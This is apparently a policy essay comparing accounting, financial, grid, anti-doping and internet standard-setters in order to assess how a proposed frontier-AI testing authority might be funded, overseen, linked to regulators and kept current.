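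Hassabis wanted his tests to apply to every frontier model whatever its origin, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Access to American customers would give some of them a reason to do so. As Kahn observes, many countries rely on US decisions about medicines, and strict AI tests might gain similar influence abroad. Neither would affect a model that a government built for its own military, or stop a developer from publishing a model openly outside the United States for anyone to download.

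### Money and membership

Industry funding creates a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is strongest when a developer can replace its evaluator. A single authority with guaranteed income would be harder to pressure with threats to switch to a rival, but it could still be lenient with the firms that created it.

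Kahn collects complaints that this has happened at FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokers as "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although the firm thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it benefits from the view that brokers behave badly, but it is still hard to see FINRA as strict when it labelled none.

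Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work into three parts. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and research institutes and civil rights groups would run the evaluations. The companies would commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

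The split directs outside money to where it does the most good. Several governments could easily share the fairly low cost of writing standards, but they may not. Regulators asked for broader funding of the international audit boards, yet the accountancy profession still supplies nearly all of the money. The proposal to tie access to funding seems easier to achieve because it requires a promise from companies rather than money from governments.

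Their recommendation to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a particular model at a particular moment, is less convincing. They argue that models change and that the science of measurement is immature. But a developer can have excellent procedures and still release a model that helps people make weapons. A process standard also postpones choosing a pass mark, the decision that most needs to be defended publicly.

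Secrecy complicates any version of the plan. A body that tests every leading model before release would learn information that spies would want and governments might classify. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials with clearance. That seems sensible, but most foreign regulators and the public would have to accept a rating without seeing the evidence for it.

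Other critics worry that some developers could be shut out. Axios notes that large developers have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, while new companies and open-source projects may not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most small firms, but the authority would decide which models count as frontier. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. The founders would therefore at first write rules mainly for themselves, and could later extend them to competitors who had no part in drafting them.

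The worry about a cartel is most serious where the plan goes beyond testing. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted it. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Courts have made exceptions for some conduct that the SEC closely supervises, such as the fixed commissions that stock exchanges once set, but developers that delayed their models by private agreement could not count on similar treatment. Agreeing on test methods carries much less legal risk, so a body without government oversight is better placed to test for dangers than to coordinate a slowdown.

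### The case for starting anyway

Supporters of a private start can point out that no well-designed public regulator was available in late 2026. The White House draft had stalled, and Amodei himself worried that Congress could take several years to act while models improved many times over. Developers can agree on a common incident-reporting form or a set of auditor qualifications without a statute. If these turn out badly, developers can change them faster than a legislature could.

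Some people prefer independence from the government on principle. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The White House's treatment of the US testing institute in 2026 supports the objection to such a regulator, but it does not show that a body controlled by developers would be independent. Developers have a direct financial interest in the evaluation results.

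The history of the electricity grid somewhat supports starting with voluntary standards, because FERC could build on the industry's own guidance once Congress acted. But Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout, and AI developers already compete much harder than the electricity companies whose voluntary system failed.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the companies' earlier offer to the G7, but only if public officials and civil society took part in the process and the results could be enforced. The companies could make that easier without waiting for a law. They could publish the authority's drafts and the reasons for its choices, let regulators inspect its records, and set a date by which it would seek formal recognition or explain why it had not. A deadline would also answer Bengio's objection, because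 developers could no longer extend the voluntary phase by never declaring the tests ready.

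## What the cases share, where they differ, and what each link would cost an AI body

The table compares eleven standard-setters, the last of which was still only a plan in late 2026.

| Standard-setter | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can block a standard | Who can order one | Who can withdraw support | How long a change took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASB | Trustees, whom the Monitoring Board approves | Donors, governments, licence fees | Any adopting government, at home | Nobody; regulators can refer an issue | Adopting governments; the SEC | 9 days under threat in 2008; 7 months in 2004–05 |
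| International audit boards | The PIOB | Mostly the accountancy profession | Any adopting country, at home; the PIOB can refuse a certificate | Nobody | Adopting countries; the profession | Years to draft; 1 month to certify |
| FASB | Its foundation's trustees | A levy on listed companies | The SEC | The SEC can write its own rule | The SEC | 3 weeks under threat in 2009 |
| FINRA | Member firms and its own board | Member firms | The SEC | The SEC can rewrite its rules | Congress | 45 days to 8 months for approval |
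| NERC | Its members | Electricity users | Industry voters; FERC and each province, at home | FERC | FERC; each province | 21.7 months on average; 77 days to meet a deadline, plus 6 months for approval |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | National bodies, partly from sales | National bodies; the Commission | The Commission can ask | The Commission | 41 months for the first AI standard, about 4 of them for the final check |
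| ICANN before 2016 | Internet groups and a nominating committee | The domain-name trade | The US | Nobody | The US | 6 years over .xxx |
| WADA | Governments and sport | Governments and sport | Two-thirds of treaty members, for the banned list | Nobody alone | Any funder | Automatic for the banned list unless enough members object |
| Basel Committee | Governors and heads of supervision | Member central banks | Any member | The governors' group | Any member, by not adopting | Agreed in 2017; US rules not yet final |
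| Network of AI institutes | Each government | Each government | Any member | Nobody | Any member | 7 months for its first guidance |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Its founders | Developers | Its founders | Nobody | Any developer | Unknown |

Governments mostly got what they wanted by using powers under their own law. The European Commission in 2008 and the SEC in 2025 would have had the same leverage over the IASB without a seat on any body overseeing it. A formal link gives regulators other rights, such as a right to be given reasons and some say over appointments. These rights work slowly, so a government in a hurry has reason to bypass them.

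At the Basel Committee, CEN and CENELEC, and the network of AI institutes, the members that pay can also block a standard. Under the planned Standards Authority, developers would do both. Elsewhere, different parties often pay and decide. With the audit boards, for example, the profession pays and each country decides whether to adopt a standard. A voluntary payer can still exert influence by threatening to stop paying, as the United States did at WADA. A compulsory levy like FASB's removes that option.

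### Keeping up with quarterly updates

The times in the last column range from nine days to nearly nine years. Government pressure explains more of that range than the number of approval steps does, since the IASB, FASB and NERC all moved fastest when a government had set a deadline or threatened to act. None of the bodies routinely writes a new standard every three months, the pace Hassabis suggested for updating tests of frontier models.

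If an AI body managed to finish a new version every three months, and a regulator took four months to check each one, as the Commission did with its first AI standard, the version in force would be four to seven months old. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as when the testers finished the version in force. If the check took one month, as the PIOB's does, the version would be one to four months old and the tasks at most 1.8 times as long. The regulator with the four-month check would also have to check two versions at once for part of each quarter, and would need the staff to read both.

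Regulators could approve only the method for producing tests, or treat silence as consent, as with FINRA's rules and WADA's list. Both save time by making it easier for tests to go unreviewed. A good compromise might be to let a new version take effect at once and give regulators a fixed period to suspend it, as the SEC has for FINRA's minor changes.

### Ten attempts or a hundred, under four designs

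Suppose a standard gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task, and new evidence persuades several regulators that it should get a hundred.

An oversight board could refer the problem and demand reasons, but only the standard-setter could change the number. A willing standard-setter could probably revise one number in less than the seven months the AI institutes spent on their first guidance. If it refused, the board might have to wait for someone's term to end, and trustees of the IFRS Foundation serve three years. Even a revised number would not bind anyone until a government wrote it into its own rules.

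When several regulators recognise a standard-setter, it still makes the choice, but that choice has more force. If their laws accept whatever the recognised body publishes, either a hundred attempts or a cut to five would become compulsory in all those countries on the same day. American courts might object to automatic adoption, so a US agency would probably have to adopt each version itself. A regulator with FERC's powers could order the body to fix the problem, perhaps within three months, but developers in the other countries would then have to follow a change that a foreign government had prompted.

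Endorsement would let each regulator decide for its own market. For example, three of five regulators might accept a standard of one hundred attempts within four months, while a fourth took eight months and the fifth kept requiring ten attempts. A developer selling in all five markets could still run one test, because the first ten of its hundred attempts would satisfy the fifth regulator. Incompatible instructions would be more burdensome, because if one regulator required a particular prompt and another forbade it, the developer would have to test twice.

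With no formal link, the standard-setter could go from ten to a hundred overnight and back the next day. The change would bind only developers that had promised to follow the standard, although California could penalise a developer that had written that promise into its safety framework. A regulator that wanted a hundred would have to make its own rule and employ people who could defend it.

### Who wins inside a private rule-maker

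Political pressure is the most obvious drawback of a link, but bodies without one face it too. European leaders pressed the IASB into its 2008 amendment before the Monitoring Board existed. The worst case among linked bodies is the PCAOB, which the SEC remade within about a year of a change of administration. The danger seems to come mainly from one government's power to dismiss a body's members or cut its funding, and much less from several governments' right to question it.

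*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that a country's economic power did not determine its influence in the IASB, ISO and IEC. In it, political scientists Büthe and Mattli summarize their findings from a survey of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. Companies and other interested groups did well when institutions at home warned them early about a coming standard and combined their views into a single position. American institutions did this well in finance and poorly in product standards, and European ones did the reverse, so American interests tended to win in finance and European interests in product standards.

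If this holds for AI, the choice of body will partly decide whose positions prevail. ISO and IEC would favour countries with experienced national standards bodies, many of them European. A small authority founded by three American companies would favour those companies, which could agree a position before anyone else had seen a draft. A seat would then do little for Kenya or Brazil unless they also got early notice of the agenda and money to prepare. European governments already prepare together for WADA's meetings, and a group of smaller countries could do the same.

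Büthe and Mattli also found that states play little part in private rule-making. That finding fits ordinary drafting better than it fits a crisis. In October 2008, the Commission's readiness to change EU law was decisive, and no amount of early notice to accountants would have had the same effect. A formal link may matter most in a crisis, when the advantages that good organisation brings over time no longer help.

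### Too many overseers, and too much trust

A body with several overseers can receive orders it cannot reconcile. Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, calls this a legitimacy dilemma, because whatever makes the body acceptable to one group makes it less acceptable to another. Companies and specialists tend to want experts in charge, whereas campaigners and many governments want broad representation. In AI, these demands soon conflict because so many of the experts work for developers.

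Black cites a description of ICANN as suffering from "multiple accountability disorder". ICANN kept changing its membership and procedures to satisfy different critics, and by 2005 had won little acceptance from any of them. But it survived, and its bylaws have since specified who can reject a budget or remove the board. This suggests that a body can answer to several overseers if each has a defined power. An AI body that answered informally to a dozen governments would be worse off than one whose charter specified which decisions those governments could review and how many of them had to agree.

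Black points out a related problem. When one body writes a standard and another enforces it, it is hard to blame the writer for poor enforcement or the enforcer for a rule it did not write. Suppose a model passes the ten-attempt test and then helps someone break into a hospital's computers. The developer could say it followed the standard, the regulator could say experts wrote it, and the experts could say they only gave advice. Endorsement deals with this better than the other designs because a named official has decided that ten attempts were enough.

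Endorsement also lends official authority to a measurement that may not deserve it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) warned that evaluation standards could create a false sense of security and draw attention away from better ways of managing risk. Refusing to endorse anything does not remove the danger, because voluntary guidance can still end up in law without any official having judged whether it is good enough for that use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed American laws and bills on outside testing of AI and found that many of the bills acknowledge that suitable standards do not yet exist and fall back on whatever guidance federal, state, international and academic bodies have published.

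### The price of having no link

A body with no link to national regulators can act fast and refuse governments' requests, as ICANN did when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain endings. But it may still depend on its funders, and nobody can order it to work on a neglected danger. The power to give such orders doesn't guarantee quick results. FERC had it and still waited ten years for a winter standard, though the wait could have been longer without it.

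General law fills some of the gap. The White House accord with AI companies has no enforcement mechanism, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into several leading developers over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expected the investigation to compel testimony and documents. Such an investigation can establish whether a company misled its customers, but it is poorly suited to deciding how many attempts a test should include.

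Governments can also influence a private body without commanding it. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) calls this orchestration, which includes providing support and publicity and convening the parties. NTIA did something similar in 2014, when it told internet users and companies to agree on a replacement for its contract with ICANN. NTIA succeeded partly because it held something they wanted. The officials who set deadlines for the AI companies in December 2026 had less to offer or withhold, at least in public.

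### What is different about AI

#### The measurements are young

An overseer of accounting standards can draw on long experience of how companies hide losses. AI testers have little comparable experience, so a regulator may be unable to tell a lenient test from a merely unreliable one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. Under that rule, a government's endorsement of a test would provide even less assurance about next year's models than it appears to.

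Specific limits also cause problems. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) note that when a rule sets a maximum score on a risk scale and safety costs money, companies will tend to build right up to the maximum. They also warn that test questions can leak into the training data for later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions.

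#### Some of the evidence has to stay secret

Hassabis wanted the standards body eventually to write "held-out" tests that developers cannot see in advance. Keeping tests hidden is scientifically sound, but it conflicts with the public consultation that nearly every accountable standard-setter promises. The body could consult on its method, including the number of attempts, and keep the questions private. Regulators would then need inspectors who are allowed to see the questions and check that the body followed its method.

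In 2026 the US government kept the method private too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it. A foreign regulator cannot sensibly recognise a standard without reading it. The Associated Press contrasted American AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI testers, because some details of AI tests could help someone build a weapon and crash data could not, but that risk does not justify withholding the whole framework.

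#### A few companies hold most of the access

Thousands of companies use the IASB's standards, so losing one would hardly affect it. An AI body might depend on five or six developers for money, staff and models. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control who tests, what they test and what they publish.

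Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access, but Kalkar and colleagues found that disputes over publishing the results had already begun. Two of the four writers work for Humane Intelligence, and all belong to organisations with an interest in independent evaluation, so they are likely to favour stronger rights for evaluators. Their point about access still matters for every kind of link. An oversight board can question the standard-setter, but if a developer has refused the standard-setter access, neither will know what the test missed.

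#### Governments buy what they are supposed to judge

Governments want to use capable AI themselves, including models that can find weaknesses in computer systems, whereas bank supervisors do not generally want banks to take more risk for the supervisors' own benefit. A defence ministry may be interested in a finding that alarms a safety regulator. A government might therefore press for a lenient test to get a model sooner, or for a severe one to keep a capability to itself.

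Government purchasing could also help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. This would not need a new regulator. But a purchasing department is responsible for whether its own systems work, and a model that is safe enough for an army's logistics office can still be dangerous when the public uses it.

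#### Rivalry limits who will join

A body that wants to cover frontier AI needs China to take part, but American politics makes that harder. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported in August that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models while its plan for a standards body stalled. Some Chinese developers also reject the idea that security comes from technical barriers. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, believes it comes from broad access, according to TechCentral.

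The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that other countries, including US allies, appeared surprised when pressure from Washington led Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their new models, and that the EU opened talks with the US government about access. At best, a shared standard would let foreign regulators see what the tests had found and judge whether such a restriction had a technical basis.

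### Certifying countries

Several researchers have proposed institutions for these conditions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, summarises a 2023 plan for an international body that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The plan is modelled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Certified countries would refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them inputs such as specialised chips. The plan excludes military systems.

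In the example about the number of attempts, the body might require every country to have a test that usually detects an ability a model shows in 2% of attempts. One regulator could meet this requirement with a hundred attempts, and another with fewer attempts and better prompts. Each regulator would defend its choice to its own voters, which makes the plan an attractive answer to the problem of foreign rules. The plan also adds a penalty, which the Basel Committee's peer reviews lack.

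But the penalty would be hardest to use against the United States and China, where it would matter most. If the United States failed certification, members would have to stop importing products that contain American AI, and the EU's response to the 2026 delays suggests that they want more access to American models. If China failed, it could plausibly say that its rivals had wanted that result. The Financial Action Task Force offers mixed evidence. Black recounts that the task force had to drop its blacklist of countries in return for help from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, although it later resumed naming countries publicly. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few major players, which would work if those players included the countries with the leading developers.

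### A standing board or a taskforce

Manheim and colleagues wanted to replace one-off standards with standards that a permanent board keeps revising. They think scattered and outdated standards are worse than inadequate, because developers can ignore some and choose among the rest. The board would write principles and issue guidance on new cases, as FASB does for accountants. A principle such as "test enough to find rare abilities" lasts longer than a fixed number such as ten, but someone still has to decide whether ten is enough.

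They preferred an independent board to direct government regulation because it could adapt faster, but admitted that it would not by itself solve capture. The proposal omits most of what would decide the board's accountability, including who would appoint and pay its members. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, had proposed a different fix for the same scattered field, a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate testing and produce standards. Developers would have to share what they know, but they would also be members of the body that judged them.

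Paskov and colleagues took up the call for a standing board and proposed a taskforce under the EU's AI Act. It could sit within the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of developers, or within its advisory forum, which can include industry and has a seat for CEN. The taskforce would update its standards about every twelve months, or sooner after a qualified alert. At the growth rate AISI reports, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle would increase nearly sixfold in twelve months, so the taskforce would have to rely heavily on alerts to keep its standards current.

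Inside the EU's institutions, the taskforce would have a clear link to a regulator that can fine developers. But it would have too many jobs, because it would write the standards, approve the evaluators and audit the results. A bad result could therefore be evidence against its own earlier decisions, much as a refused certificate would be for the PIOB. It would also answer only to the EU, although Paskov and colleagues hoped that other countries would copy its standards.

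### What later work has answered

European practice has met part of the taskforce's purpose by other means. The EU's code of practice calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and the AI institutes' 2026 guidance explains how to run some of them. Neither assigns an independent panel to revise the standards every year.

Brundage and colleagues fill some of the gaps in the board proposal. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from a government. Trager and Paskov are among the many co-authors, although the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, which suits AI better than a fixed-term certificate.

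The paper appeared in January 2026, the same month the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and installed a new chair. The model can still work if a law gives the members fixed terms and the body a protected levy, though American courts have limited how far Congress can shield such officials. Brundage and colleagues also want the body to innovate as fast as the private sector, which is difficult if the government must approve every standard, unless approval has a short deadline.

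American states have started with the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring a state agency to designate qualified evaluators by 2028, though developers don't have to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. All three would increase demand for evaluation standards, and an evaluator designated in California could apply a test that no public authority anywhere has approved.

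Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies it commissioned, suggests asking which functions AI needs rather than which institution it should copy. Microsoft proposes starting with industry standards and building domestic regulation and international agreements on them. That order makes sense for file formats and reporting templates, but for the number of attempts, regulators would be building on a choice about acceptable risk that the industry had already made.

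None of the later proposals settles which government should approve an international body's standards. Brundage and colleagues write of "final government approval", which is clear enough inside one country but not when several governments are involved. If all of them must approve a standard, each has a veto. If a majority is enough, some governments must enforce a standard they rejected. If each approves standards separately, different markets will again have different rules. Separate approvals may be tolerable when the rules differ only in how many attempts a test must include, because one long test can satisfy several rules at once, but different rules on prompts, secret questions and pass marks are harder to combine.
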